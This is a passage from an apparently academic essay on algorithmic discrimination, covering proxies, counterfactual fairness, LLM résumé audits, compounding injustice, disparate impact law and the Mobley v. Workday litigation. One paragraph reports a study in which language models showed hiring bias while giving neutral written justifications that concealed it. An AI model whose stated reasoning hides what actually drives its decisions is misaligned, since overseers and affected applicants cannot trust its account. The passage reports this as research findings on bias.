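**Strong correlation.** All twenty graduates of women's colleges are women, so having attended one reveals an applicant's sex. But 480 of the other 980 engineers are also women, so not having attended one is almost no evidence of sex. Veteran status had the same asymmetry, since nearly all veterans were men but non-veterans included both sexes. The Court gave this as one reason for not treating the preference as sex discrimination. A definition of a proxy based on correlation therefore has to specify which direction matters and how strong the correlation must be. Correlation also shows only that a trait could stand in for race or sex, not that a model uses it that way. *Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (Weerts, Kelly-Lyth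 and colleagues, 2024) proposes separate tests under EU law for whether a trait could stand in this way (proxy capacity) and whether a model uses it to do so (proxy use).

Prince and Schwarcz call a trait a proxy if it would stop predicting the outcome once sex or race was taken into account. In a hiring example, half of the graduates of women's colleges succeeded, compared with 60% of everyone else, so attending a women's college seems to predict failure. Among women alone, however, the success rate is 50% whether or not they went to such a college. The college predicts success only because it reveals sex. A ban on using sex would be pointless if employers could use the college instead.

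ZIP code is different because it still predicts default after the lender takes race into account. Black applicants from South default more often than Black applicants from North, and the same is true of White applicants, probably because neighborhood also reflects income. On this account, ZIP code isn't a proxy for race, which many people find hard to accept given the history of housing segregation. Veteran status wasn't a proxy for sex either, since the legislature wanted to reward military service itself.

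**Past injustice.** Hellman once proposed, and then criticized, the view that ZIP code is a proxy for race because past discrimination explains their correlation. The same reasoning applies to the veterans' preference, because the military barred women from most positions. It probably also applies to women's colleges, since many leading colleges once refused women. But this view misses proxies that don't result from past injustice. If a life insurer may not use genetic information, its model might instead use membership in a Facebook support group for people with a genetic disease. Membership looks like a clear proxy for the disease, but people with the disease would join even if nobody had ever treated them unjustly.

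Gabbrielle Johnson defends a stronger version in *The Hard Proxy Problem* (2025). As Hellman explains it, a trait is a proxy if a decision-maker's use of it picks out the people it does because of "a causal-explanatory chain that is initiated by acts of discrimination". On Johnson's account, proxies are intentional in the philosophical sense of being about something, but nobody has to intend them. The trait also need not currently correlate with race or sex. Suppose banks made few loans in a Black neighborhood for decades and its houses decayed. If White families later moved in and a lender now refuses them because of the decay, the ZIP code could still be a proxy for race, although most of the people it burdens are White.

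Johnson's view explains why a proxy seems to be connected to race in a way that a coincidence is not. But past injustice has shaped a great many traits, so income would also count as a proxy for race, and a lender can hardly ignore income. Another objection, from Hellman, is that Johnson sets out to describe what proxies are but looks for them in cases that feel "morally dubious", so Johnson may instead be identifying traits that people should not use.

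**Intention.** In *Feeney*, the Court held that the preference would count as sex discrimination only if the legislature had adopted it "because of" its effect on women, not merely "in spite of" that effect, and it found no such purpose. On this account, the model that marks down women's colleges and the lender that uses ZIP codes are using proxies only if someone chose those traits in order to exclude women or Black applicants. Almost no trait that a model finds by itself will therefore count as a proxy.

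A test based on intention may also be too broad. Some American universities prefer applicants whose parents did not go to college, partly to admit more Black and Latino students after the Supreme Court banned racial preferences in 2023. If deliberately using one trait to select for another always creates a proxy, this preference is a proxy for race. The Justice Department took that position in a July 2025 memorandum. A critic could reply that only an intention to harm a group creates a proxy.

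Hellman thinks each account matches a way people really use the word, so arguing about which is correct is fruitless. The useful question is when people should treat a trait as if it were race or sex, and the answer depends on what discrimination is and why certain traits deserve protection. Since she accepts the causes view and thinks protected traits matter because of what their use expresses, she asks whether using the substitute would express something similar. Rejecting Wellesley graduates expresses much the same as rejecting women. ZIP code is a closer case, but lenders' well-known history of excluding Black neighborhoods makes it plausible that using it expresses something similar to using race. Preferring the children of parents without degrees does not demean anyone in the way that selecting by race might. By the same reasoning, a preference for veterans probably expresses gratitude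 for service more than contempt for women, though someone who thinks discrimination is wrong because it harms people or limits their freedom could reasonably judge the preference more severely.

### Counterfactual fairness

Computer scientists have tried to avoid listing proxies by asking what would have happened to the same person if their race or sex had been different. Kusner, Loftus and colleagues (2017), in *Counterfactual Fairness*, give the best-known definition. Let *A* be the protected attribute, *X* the other recorded facts and Ŷ the prediction. Ŷ[*A*←*a*′] is the prediction the person would have received if *A* had been *a*′. A predictor is counterfactually fair if, for every person with *X* = *x* and *A* = *a*, every possible prediction *y* and every alternative *a*′,

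P(Ŷ[*A*←*a*] = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*) = P(Ŷ[*A*←*a*′] = *y* | *X* = *x*, *A* = *a*)

To apply the definition, an auditor needs a causal model, a set of equations for how race affects the other facts about an applicant. Suppose income in thousands of dollars is 60 − 12*A* + *U*, where *A* is 1 for Black applicants and 0 for White ones, and *U* is everything else that affects income. The lender ignores race and approves anyone who earns at least $50,000, so it refuses a Black applicant who earns $45,000.

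The auditor calculates the applicant's *U*, which is 45 − 60 + 12 = −3, then changes *A* to 0, keeps *U* the same and recalculates the income as $57,000. The lender would have approved this applicant if they had been White, so its rule is not counterfactually fair. The lender could instead approve everyone whose *U* is at least −10. The minimum income would then be $50,000 for White applicants and $38,000 for Black applicants, and this applicant would get the loan whether they were Black or White.

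A lender has to know applicants' race to use this rule, so counterfactual fairness can require lenders to use race rather than ignore it. It may also mean lending to people who are less able to repay, since they have to pay the installments from a salary that discrimination has reduced. The result also depends on the causal model. If being Black lowered income by only $4,000, the applicant would have earned $49,000 as a White person and the lender would still have refused them. Nobody can observe this hypothetical income to check which equation is right.

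A narrower test changes only a proxy. In a definition by Kilbertus and colleagues that *The Causal Fairness Field Guide* presents, a predictor does not discriminate through a proxy *P*, such as a name, if

P(Ŷ | do(*P* = *p*)) = P(Ŷ | do(*P* = *p*′))

Here "do" means setting the proxy to a value instead of observing it. The lender passes this test for names because changing the name on the application leaves the income at $45,000, and the lender still refuses the loan. The two tests give different results for this lender because only counterfactual fairness lets income change along with race.

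### Whether race and sex can change on their own

Both tests assume that race and sex are separate from traits such as income and education. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann deny this in *What's Sex Got to Do with Machine Learning?* (2020). Suppose a model that has no information about applicants' sex learns that math majors make good programmers. Parents and teachers steer boys toward math and girls away from it. If part of being male in this society is being the kind of person who is likely to study math, the model is still using sex when it favors math majors.

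This creates a problem for any test that changes sex and holds everything else fixed. An auditor who turns a male math major into a female math major keeps part of what made the applicant socially male, but changing the major too would mean comparing people with different qualifications. Hu similarly argues that if being Black partly consists in being subject to social disadvantage and heavy policing, deleting the racial label does not make a model blind to race.

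Naftali Weinberger replies that a test of discrimination can change the signals of race or sex instead of race or sex itself. An employer reading an application sees only signals, such as a name or a pronoun, and an auditor can change those without settling what race is. If the employer then treats the application differently, the signal caused the difference. This explains what researchers test when they change the names on résumés. It does not settle whether a model that scores math majors higher is using sex, because someone must still decide whether a math degree is a signal of sex, a part of it or only a qualification.

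Hellman thinks it often makes no practical difference whether a trait is a proxy for a protected attribute or part of it. An employer that refuses to hire wheelchair users discriminates on the basis of disability either way. The dispute still matters for traits such as majoring in math, where there is a good reason to use the trait and its connection to sex is looser.

### What résumé audits have found

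Weinberger's approach fits the many recent studies in which researchers give a language model the same résumé with different signals of identity. In the test by Gao and colleagues, the only model from 2023 favored White names and some newer ones favored Black names. The results for sex were similar. Across 48,048 pairs of male and female profiles per model, GPT-3.5-turbo output "yes" for men 1.92 percentage points more often than for women. Ten of the other twelve models favored women, by 0.18 to 5.80 points, and two showed no significant gap.

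Larger gaps appear when the task is more realistic. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested models including GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash, partly on real information technology résumés. Every prompt included a warning against bias. The models showed little bias with a simple prompt. When the researchers added details such as the company's name and culture, or an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates, interview rates differed by up to 12 percentage points. Every gap favored Black and female candidates. In their written reasoning, the models gave neutral justifications that did not reveal the bias.

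Karvonen and Marks also replaced the names with membership of a college's alumni network. Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, stood for Black candidates, and Georgetown and Emory for White ones. This was enough to produce bias. A college also signals prestige and region, but the bias shrank when the researchers suppressed the models' internal representation of race, which suggests that race was at least part of the cause. To suppress it, they compared a model's average internal activity on texts about Black and White people, then moved its activity to the midpoint between the two averages during each decision. This usually cut gaps to under one point. The method removes information about race more thoroughly than deleting names does, but it requires access to the model's internals, which employers who rent a commercial model don't usually have.

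In *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 résumés, one for every combination of two sexes and six racial or ethnic groups, and had five models estimate a salary for each version. When instructed to consider the whole profile, every model gave the male versions higher average estimates, by between 0.98% and 2.82%, whether it played an ordinary recruiter or a senior expert. Differences by race were less consistent.

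The male and female versions differed in their descriptions as well as their names. The female version might describe an "understanding" professional and "people manager", and the male version a "technical" professional and "technical lead". To separate these signals, Keita and colleagues combined male names and pronouns with female-coded descriptions, and the reverse, in 300 of the résumés. The male-coded descriptions raised the estimate in all eight tested combinations of model and role, while the male names and pronouns did so in four. Where the names and pronouns had a detectable effect, they explained between a third and three fifths of the gap. An employer might reasonably pay a technical lead more, so part of the overall gap may not be a response to sex.

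### Why the audits disagree

The age of the model can't fully explain which sex it favors. GPT-3.5 favored men when Gao and colleagues asked for a yes or no and when Keita and colleagues asked for a salary. But in JobFair, a résumé-scoring study, GPT-3.5 was biased against men in health care, finance and construction, according to *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026). The same review reports that nearly all of the 22 models Rozado tested across 70 professions favored women. It suggests that the direction of bias may depend on how researchers frame the task and on gendered language in job descriptions.

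The type of model matters too. *AI tools show biases in ranking job applicants' names* (University of Washington, 2024) reports racial and gender bias in three models that ranked résumés. According to Keita and colleagues, these models favored female names in only 11.1% of cases. They were embedding models, which turn texts into lists of numbers and compare the lists, and they were not prompted to act as a hiring manager.

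Averages can also hide opposite effects on men and women of the same race. An, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring gender and racial biases in large language models*, gave models including GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o about 361,000 fictitious résumés with randomized qualifications. The models favored women and disadvantaged Black men, the researchers write in VoxDev's *AI in hiring*. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) adds that Black women received higher scores. If Black men lost a point and an equal number of Black women gained one, a study that compared only Black and White candidates would find no gap.

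### What changing a name can show

In a name swap, two applications differ only in the name. If the model consistently treats one worse, something about the name caused the difference. On the causes view, this is direct discrimination if the model is responding to the race or sex that the name signals. But names also signal education, income and citizenship, so the model might be responding to class. Researchers can reduce this problem by using many names for each group, but they can't remove it if one group's names generally suggest lower incomes.

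Names can change many individual decisions even when the average gap between groups is small. In the test by Gao and colleagues, Llama-3.1-8B, one of Meta's models, favored Black names by 3.0 percentage points overall. It gave the two candidates different answers in 3,643 of 24,024 pairs, or 15%, favoring the Black candidate in about 2,180 of those pairs and the White candidate in about 1,460. Some of these differences may reflect reactions to particular names rather than to race, but the applicants still lost an interview over something irrelevant to the job. *Bias in the Tails*, which analyzed nearly a million résumé summaries, also warns that name effects can run in both directions and that standard fairness audits can miss them.

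The results also apply only to the model, instructions and type of output tested. An employer who adds a company description or asks for a salary instead of a yes or no may get a different bias, as Karvonen and Marks found even with warnings in place. None of these studies observed real hiring, where a person may overrule the model.

Finally, a name swap can't detect bias that enters through the rest of the application. An auditor who changed the names on applications to the neighborhood lender would find no effect, because the lender never reads the names.

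## Unequal outcomes and past injustice

The neighborhood lender is easy to criticize because it could have checked its applicants' incomes and didn't. A more careful lender might have accurate records, never see race, and score people by their savings, because borrowers with little saved have little to fall back on if they lose a job. In this example, it receives 1,000 Black and 1,000 White applicants. In both groups, 10% of those with at least three months' savings would default, compared with 30% of those with less. Seven hundred of the White applicants have at least three months' savings, but only 400 of the Black applicants do, largely because past discrimination kept the Black applicants' parents and grandparents from buying homes that later rose in value.

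With the usual threshold of 0.2, the lender refuses 600 Black and 300 White applicants. If it gains $1,000 from each repaid loan and loses $4,000 on each default, like the earlier lender, it earns an average of $500 per loan to applicants with savings and would lose an average of $500 per loan to those without. The scores are calibrated within groups, and savings predict default equally well for both races, so the lender can answer most complaints about skewed measurement or proxies. But among the applicants it refuses, 420 Black and 210 White applicants would have repaid.

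### Adding to an earlier wrong

Hellman thinks a decision can be objectionable even if the prediction behind it is accurate. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Past injustice and future harm* describes Hellman's example of a woman whose partner abuses her. Abuse raises her chance of dying, so a life insurer has a reason to charge her more. It still seems unjust to make her pay more because someone abused her, even though the insurer is not relying on a false stereotype.

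Hellman explains this with the anti-compounding injustice principle. If an action would increase the harm that someone has suffered from an earlier injustice, that is a reason not to do it. The principle appears to apply to the lender's refusals, even though the lender is free of prejudice. An earlier injustice left many Black applicants with little saved, the lender refuses them because they have little saved, and the refusal may also keep them from owning a home or a business.

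Better data can help when past injustice has skewed the records. But when injustice has caused real differences in wealth or health, a more accurate model may reflect those differences more fully. In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, Hellman says that data-driven decisions differ from older ones only in degree, but could compound more injustice because institutions make more of them and use more data.

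The idea has a legal history. Hellman (2017), in *Indirect Discrimination and the Duty to Avoid Compounding Injustice*, discusses a 1969 case in which a federal appeals court struck down a paper mill's seniority system. The mill had once reserved its better jobs for White workers, so a rule that rewarded years spent in those jobs kept Black workers out of them. But the mill was adding to its own past discrimination, while the lender had no part in what happened to its applicants' grandparents.

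The principle gives the lender a reason to approve the loans, but other reasons may outweigh it. Lippert-Rasmussen argues in *Using (Un)Fair Algorithms in an Unjust World* that the principle is appealing partly because of a separate duty of proportionality. For instance, a long detention based on a risk score may be out of proportion to anything the defendant has done. The defendant would have a serious complaint even if bad luck, rather than injustice, had raised the score.

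### Patterns of disadvantage

Eidelson (2021), in *Patterned Inequality, Compounding Injustice, and Algorithmic Prediction*, doubts that compounding past injustice is what makes such decisions objectionable. He is more concerned about their future effects. If lenders keep refusing mainly Black applicants, race will go on predicting who owns a home, and Black children will start life with less. Such patterns undermine equality of status and opportunity. An accurate model can sustain them when a more random procedure would not.

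The two arguments lead to the same conclusion about the lender but not about every case. If a guardian stole one applicant's savings, refusing that applicant a loan compounds an injustice but adds to no social pattern. Suppose instead that a drought nobody could have prevented ruined the farms of an ethnic minority, whose members are still poor. Refusing them loans deepens a pattern of inequality without compounding any injustice. Hellman agrees that such patterns are harmful but denies that they explain all the unease about prediction. Her insurance example supports her view, since the higher premium would seem unjust even if the woman were the only victim of abuse in the country.

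Hellman's and Eidelson's arguments also differ on whether the lender wrongs anyone. If Hellman is right, each refused applicant whose poverty results from injustice may have a personal complaint. Eidelson's argument gives society a reason to change the lender's practice, but it doesn't imply that the lender wrongs any particular applicant.

Equality of opportunity can support either the lender or its critics. The textbook chapter *Relative notions of fairness* describes a narrow view that people who are similar now should be treated similarly, and the lender meets this standard. On a more demanding view, decision-makers should discount differences that result from past injustice, even if this makes their decisions somewhat less accurate. On the broadest view, society should be organized so that people of similar ability and ambition can achieve similar outcomes, which no lender can bring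 about alone.

### Why this lender should pay

Approving all 600 refused Black applicants would cost the lender $300,000 of its $550,000 expected profit, and it could fairly object to paying for a wrong that others committed. The burden would also be uneven, because a lender in a rich suburb would pay almost nothing, while one that served many poor Black customers might go out of business or close its branches in their neighborhoods. If it raised interest rates instead, Black borrowers with savings would bear some of the cost.

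Hellman could answer that her principle concerns what the lender is about to do, regardless of who caused the original harm. This is fair, but it leaves open how much the lender must sacrifice. It seems reasonable to expect the lender to collect better information or offer a smaller loan, but much less reasonable to expect it to give up most of its profit. Eidelson's argument suggests a public remedy, because one lender has little effect on a national pattern. A government could guarantee some of the loans and spread the cost among taxpayers.

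In a 2019 Yale Law Journal article on criminal risk assessment, Mayson also traces the problem to prediction itself rather than to any particular model. All prediction uses the past to guess the future, so in an unequal society it will project past inequality forward. She argues that removing inputs linked to race, equalizing predictions between races or abandoning algorithms is at best superficial and at worst counterproductive. In the lending example, a loan officer who asked about savings without using a model would refuse the same people.

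Another objection draws on Goel's point that some borrowers would have been better off without a loan. Of the 600 Black applicants refused, 180 would have defaulted. Suppose a loan is worth $3,000 to a borrower who repays it, and a default costs the borrower $6,000. An applicant with a 30% risk then gains 0.7 × $3,000 − 0.3 × $6,000 = $300 on average, so refusal makes that applicant worse off in expectation. If a default costs $9,000, the average gain becomes a loss of $600, so at least in expectation, refusal leaves the applicant better off and doesn't compound the earlier injustice.

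With the first set of figures, a borrower can expect to gain from a loan whenever the risk of default is below one third, but the lender only approves loans when the risk is below one fifth. The complaint about compounding is strongest for applicants between those two thresholds, who would probably benefit from a loan that the lender expects to lose money on. The lender may not know how much a default would harm these applicants, and some would rather judge that risk for themselves.

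### What disparate impact law requires

The US doctrine of disparate impact offers a compromise. It dates from *Griggs v. Duke Power* (1971), in which the Supreme Court ruled against a company that required a high school diploma and test scores for many jobs. The requirements excluded Black workers at a much higher rate, and the company could not show that they had anything to do with the work. Congress wrote the doctrine into employment law in 1991. A case has three stages:

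1. The plaintiff shows that a specific practice has an unequal effect on a protected group.
2. The defendant shows that the practice serves a legitimate business need.
3. The plaintiff can still win by showing that another practice would serve that need with a less unequal effect.

The careful lender fails at the first stage because it approves 40% of Black applicants and 70% of White applicants. Under federal hiring guidelines from 1978, a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate counted as evidence of adverse impact. The lender's ratio is 57%. At the second stage, the lender can point out that savings predict default. The remaining question is whether it had a better option.

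*Relative notions of fairness* suggests two reasons for asking an institution to justify unequal outcomes. First, the disparity may reveal that someone is using a neutral rule to hide deliberate discrimination. Second, even if nobody intended the disparity, a rule that burdens one group without serving the institution's goals works much like a rule against that group. Neither reason applies to the careful lender, who uses a relevant rule and isn't using it to hide discrimination.

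Disparate impact law therefore demands less than Hellman's principle might seem to. It lets a lender keep compounding injustice if the lender has a good business reason and no better option. This makes the law easier to defend against the objection about cost, since an institution has to change only if the change would still meet its needs.

### Searching for a less discriminatory model

Many different models can predict an outcome about equally well. Suppose the lender tries a second model, which uses records of rent payments instead of savings:

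| | Savings model | Rent model |
|---|---|---|
| Black applicants approved | 400 | 500 |
| White applicants approved | 700 | 600 |
| Approved applicants who default | 110 | 110 |
| Refused applicants who would repay | 630 | 630 |
| Expected profit | $550,000 | $550,000 |

The rent model makes the same number of errors of each type but narrows the gap in approval rates from 30 percentage points to 10. In a disparate impact case, this would be strong evidence of a less discriminatory alternative.

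To find such a model, a developer can train hundreds of candidates on the same records, varying the inputs and settings. The developer discards any that perform noticeably worse on records held back from training, then compares the approval rates of the rest. The chosen model must be tested again on fresh records, because the smallest gap among hundreds of models may be partly luck. Someone must also decide how much profit the lender should give up. Giving up 1% would mean $5,500 here, enough for only 11 more loans to applicants without savings. Outsiders rarely have the data to run such a search, so there is a good case for requiring lenders to do it.

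The rent model refuses 90 fewer Black applicants who would repay, but 90 more White applicants who would. Those White applicants might object that the lender chose the model because of its racial effects. In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court ruled for mostly White firefighters after a city threw out a promotion exam because too few Black candidates had scored well enough. But those firefighters had already taken the exam. A lender that compares models before anyone applies takes nothing away from an identified person, and no applicant has a right to the savings model just because the lender built it first. The model the lender chooses also still scores each applicant without using race.

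### Parity that makes people worse off

If no alternative model closes the gap, the lender could change its decisions until it approves the same share of each group. But it can do this in very different ways:

| | Black applicants approved | White applicants approved | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original decisions | 400 | 700 | $550,000 |
| Refuse 300 more White applicants | 400 | 400 | $400,000 |
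| Approve 300 more Black applicants | 700 | 700 | $400,000 |

Both changes achieve statistical parity and cost the lender $150,000. In the first, 300 White applicants with savings lose their loans, including 270 who would have repaid, and no Black applicant gains one. In the second, 300 more Black applicants get loans. Of these, 210 repay, but the other 90 may end up worse off. An auditor who looked only at the gap in approval rates would rate the two changes equally.

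Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell criticize fairness methods for achieving parity in the first way, which philosophers call levelling down. This can happen without anyone intending it. If a default cost the lender $4,500 instead of $4,000, refusing the 300 White applicants would cost $135,000 and approving the 300 Black applicants would cost $195,000. A program instructed to reach parity at the lowest cost would then refuse the White applicants. Mittelstadt and colleagues recommend "levelling up" instead, by setting a minimum standard of performance for every group.

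Some egalitarians would reply that the first policy is better in one respect, because it removes an inequality, even if it is worse overall. Relative position can also matter in practice, since fewer loans to White buyers might lower prices for Black buyers bidding on the same houses. But on Hellman's view the policy achieves nothing, because the lender still refuses the same 600 Black applicants. Eidelson's concern about patterns supports the policy only weakly, since it narrows the gap without improving anyone's access to credit.

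### A separate threshold for each group

The lender could level up by setting a different threshold for each race. Suppose it had finer scores and approved Black applicants with a risk of up to 30% and White applicants with a risk of up to 20%. It would then lend to a Black applicant with a 25% risk and refuse a White applicant with the same risk. The White applicant could call this direct discrimination, and US law largely supports that claim. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act bars lenders from treating applicants worse because of race, and since 1991 US law has barred employers from using different cutoff scores for different races on employment tests.

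Whether it is morally wrong to set a higher threshold for White applicants depends partly on why direct discrimination is wrong. The higher threshold does not seem to express contempt for White applicants or deny that their interests matter, so they have a weaker complaint if discrimination is wrong because it is disrespectful or demeaning. They have a stronger complaint on Moreau's account, because a White applicant near the threshold now has to treat race as a drawback. The lender would have refused the same applicant under a single threshold of 20%, but the applicant can still object to being treated differently.

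Hellman's argument supports trying to avoid compounding injustice, while Eidelson's supports trying to break up a racial pattern. Race is a rough guide for the first aim, because a threshold based on race would help a Black applicant from a rich family but not a White applicant whose guardian stole their savings. For the second aim, race is the obvious trait to use. A lender could avoid classifying applicants by race by favoring those whose parents never owned a home, but a government that regards any deliberate stand-in for race as a proxy would object to that too.

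### The retreat from disparate impact

Until recently, federal agencies treated disparate impact as an established part of discrimination law. On April 23, 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces employment discrimination law, to stop using disparate impact (Bloomberg Government, *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action*). The Federal Trade Commission stopped enforcing such claims in August 2026 (Berry, 2026, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*).

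The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) went further and made three changes to Regulation B, the lending rule that implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, according to Rouzer (2026), in *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*. It removed liability for disparate impact. It narrowed the ban on discouraging people from applying, which had covered lenders that avoided marketing to Black communities. It also prohibited certain types of special purpose credit programs, which lenders had used to extend credit to disadvantaged groups. These programs were among the few legal ways to approximate setting separate thresholds.

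The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers sued the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) on October 29, 2026, over its changes to fair lending rules. It is the second suit against the changes, according to Law360's *CFPB Faces 2nd Suit Over Bid To 'Erase' Fair Lending Rules*.

The administration's main moral argument is that the doctrine encourages the discrimination it is supposed to prevent. A company that fears a lawsuit over unequal numbers may quietly adjust its decisions by race until the numbers match. When the bureau proposed the change in November 2025, it argued on legal grounds that the credit statute prohibits discrimination but contains no language about effects. Supporters of the old rule answer that congressional reports from the 1970s endorsed an effects test.

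The worry about quotas is partly justified, because a cautious company may equalize its numbers across groups rather than risk years in court. But the doctrine doesn't require equal numbers. The careful lender could keep its 30-point gap if it had a business justification and no better alternative. Removing the doctrine would also remove the pressure to look for alternatives like the rent model, which would cost the lender nothing.

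Rouzer's article is a press release from the National Consumer Law Center, which represents the plaintiffs. It says that lenders deny mortgages to applicants of color more often regardless of credit score, income and loan size, and that the gap in homeownership between Black and White Americans was 30 percentage points in 2022, wider than in 1960. These figures are evidence of a persistent disparity, the kind of harm that a ban on direct discrimination alone can't address. They don't establish that lenders treat similar applicants differently, because the careful lender would produce the same gap in denials in a study that did not account for savings.

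An agency can stop bringing cases, but it cannot repeal the employment statute, and private plaintiffs can still sue. Courts also do not have to accept the bureau's reading of the credit statute, because the Supreme Court's 2024 decision in *Loper Bright* ended judicial deference to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, filed the best-known private suit over automated hiring on February 21, 2023. He sued Workday, the screening software company, over more than 100 consecutive rejections since 2017. In January 2024, the court dismissed his complaint but let him revise it, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc.*

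Workday argued that it was only a software vendor and that discrimination law applied to the employers. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected this argument in her *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (July 12, 2024). She reasoned that the employment statutes also cover an employer's agents, and that Mobley had plausibly alleged that employers delegated the rejection of candidates to Workday's tools. Lin contrasted Workday with the maker of a spreadsheet that an employer uses to filter out everyone over 40. The spreadsheet's maker would not be liable, because the spreadsheet plays no part in deciding whom to hire.

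Lin also asked about a hypothetical vendor that secretly designs its tool to reject graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know about this to be liable for intentional discrimination. Lin reasoned that if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be, and employers could escape the law by handing their decisions to software.

The disparate impact claims survived. Mobley had to allege a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and connect the two. Lin found that his repeated rejections and his claims about biased training data were enough at this early stage. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied, which suggested that no person had read the application. But she dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination because he argued that Workday knew about the effects of its tools, and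 under the court's precedents, knowing about an effect is not the same as intending it. His case therefore depends on disparate impact, the doctrine that federal agencies have abandoned.

The rejections alone are weaker evidence than they may seem. Columbus' BIN 1230 reports that plaintiffs cite testimony that Workday's platform handled more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers in 2024, or about one offer for every 13 applications. If the decisions were independent, an applicant with that chance of an offer each time would have about a 1 in 2,600 chance of 100 straight rejections, but an applicant with a 2% chance each time would have a 13% chance. A court needs to know how similar applicants of other races and ages fared.

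On May 16, 2025, Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which other applicants over 40 could choose to join. Workday then argued that the federal age discrimination law lets employees, but not job applicants, bring disparate impact claims. Bussing's *What the Court Actually did in Mobley v. Workday* explains that Lin rejected this argument on March 6, 2026. Workday had also cited *Loper Bright* as a reason to disregard the EEOC's interpretation, but a court can agree with an agency's interpretation even when it doesn't have to defer to it.

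In the same ruling, Lin dismissed a disability claim by a plaintiff with cancer and asthma because the complaint did not allege that Workday's tools could detect such conditions. On June 22 she let an amended disability claim proceed. The amended claim alleged that hiring algorithms can infer illness from signs such as medical leave, according to Maatman, Brown and Underwood in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*. Lin also allowed claims under California law because Workday allegedly runs its tools from its headquarters there. She dismissed an Asian American plaintiff's race claim because the plaintiffs had not obtained permission to add it.

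*Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026) reports Workday's response that its technology "looks only at job qualifications, not protected traits like race, age, or disability". Even if this is true, it does not rebut a disparate impact claim, which concerns the effects of a neutral rule. In the latest ruling, reported on July 6, Lin refused to let Workday appeal immediately over the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

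The plaintiffs asked in September to represent nationwide classes of applicants. On November 10, Workday opposed this and asked Lin to break up the age collective, which more than 15,000 people have joined. According to Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), Workday argues that there is no evidence its AI features scored most of these people. It also says the plaintiffs' expert did not analyze age, which was not in the data, and declined to give an opinion on causation. Workday adds that the plaintiffs report the same rejections and silence from the 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature as from nearly 500 that had not.

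The last comparison is weak evidence of whether the features made any difference, because it doesn't cover all applicants. People who join a lawsuit over rejections will mostly report rejections, whatever software the employer used. A better test would compare how often older and younger applicants with similar qualifications advanced at employers with and without each feature. Lin will hear both motions on March 9, 2027.

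## Being judged by generalization, by chance, or by one model everywhere

People can have a complaint about a decision even if every group fares equally well. A defendant may object that a court lengthened his sentence because of what other people did. A loan applicant may object that an equally accurate model would have approved her, or that every lender she approaches uses the model that refused her.

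### Judged by what similar people did

Many people believe they have a right to be treated as individuals, and a statistical model seems to violate that right because it judges each person by other people's records. In *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment*, Singh and Castillo (2026) compiled records of 17,542 releases from prisons in Catalonia, Spain. People under 30 returned to prison for a new crime after 50% of releases, and older people after 36%. Suppose a judge gives a 25-year-old man six months more than a 40-year-old for a similar burglary because of these figures.

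The simplest version of the right would forbid judging anyone by what similar people did. Frederick Schauer, a legal scholar, and Lippert-Rasmussen reply that every judgment about a person relies on generalization. If the judge ignored the 25-year-old's age and looked instead at his two earlier convictions, the convictions would help predict his behavior only because people with two convictions reoffend more often than people with none. A right against generalization would therefore rule out all prediction, including by experienced judges. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, both writers also think equality sometimes requires ignoring individual differences. An airport, for instance, scans every passenger's bag although few pose any risk.

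On this view, if the judge makes a mistake, it is using too crude a generalization. Suppose only 30% of 25-year-olds who have finished drug treatment and kept a job return to prison. If the defendant has done both, his extra six months are based on the wrong number, and better data would correct it. But better data would not help a 25-year-old whose estimated risk remained 50%, who could also ask why he should spend longer in prison for being young.

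Eidelson and the philosopher Renée Jorgensen defend narrower rights that allow some generalizations. Eidelson thinks a decision-maker may use group statistics but must consider how a person's own choices set them apart from the group. The judge may start from the defendant's age but must give weight to the treatment and the job. Jorgensen holds that people must be able to anticipate which facts the law will use to predict their behavior, and to choose to avoid fitting them. She also objects to treating unchosen traits, or signs of an unjust distribution of resources, as evidence that someone has broken the law.

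Jorgensen's reasoning gives the second 25-year-old a complaint about being judged by his age, because he could not have chosen to be 40. Eidelson's may not, because he has done nothing to set himself apart from other young men. Schauer is right that judging him by his age and judging him by his earlier convictions are both generalizations, but that does not make them morally equivalent. He could have avoided the convictions by obeying the law, so a judge may have good reason to count them and not his age, even if both predict reoffending equally well.

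Neighborhood seems a worse reason for a longer sentence than age. Every older defendant was once young, but a defendant from a poor neighborhood may never be able to afford to leave, and arrest rates there partly reflect where police patrol. However, courts often give young people shorter sentences because they are less mature, so using age to lengthen a sentence would count youth both for and against the defendant. These objections are strongest when the state punishes someone. A car insurer that charges a 20-year-old more doesn't blame the driver for other people's accidents.

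### Equally accurate models that disagree

Even if it is acceptable to judge people by generalizations, a developer may have many equally good ones to choose from. *Predictive Multiplicity in Classification* (2019) defines predictive multiplicity as the ability of a prediction problem to have competing models that are about equally accurate but make conflicting predictions. Suppose two models are each wrong about 20 of 100 past borrowers. They are equally accurate, but the number of borrowers they disagree about could be anywhere from zero, if they make the same mistakes, to 40, if their mistakes don't overlap.

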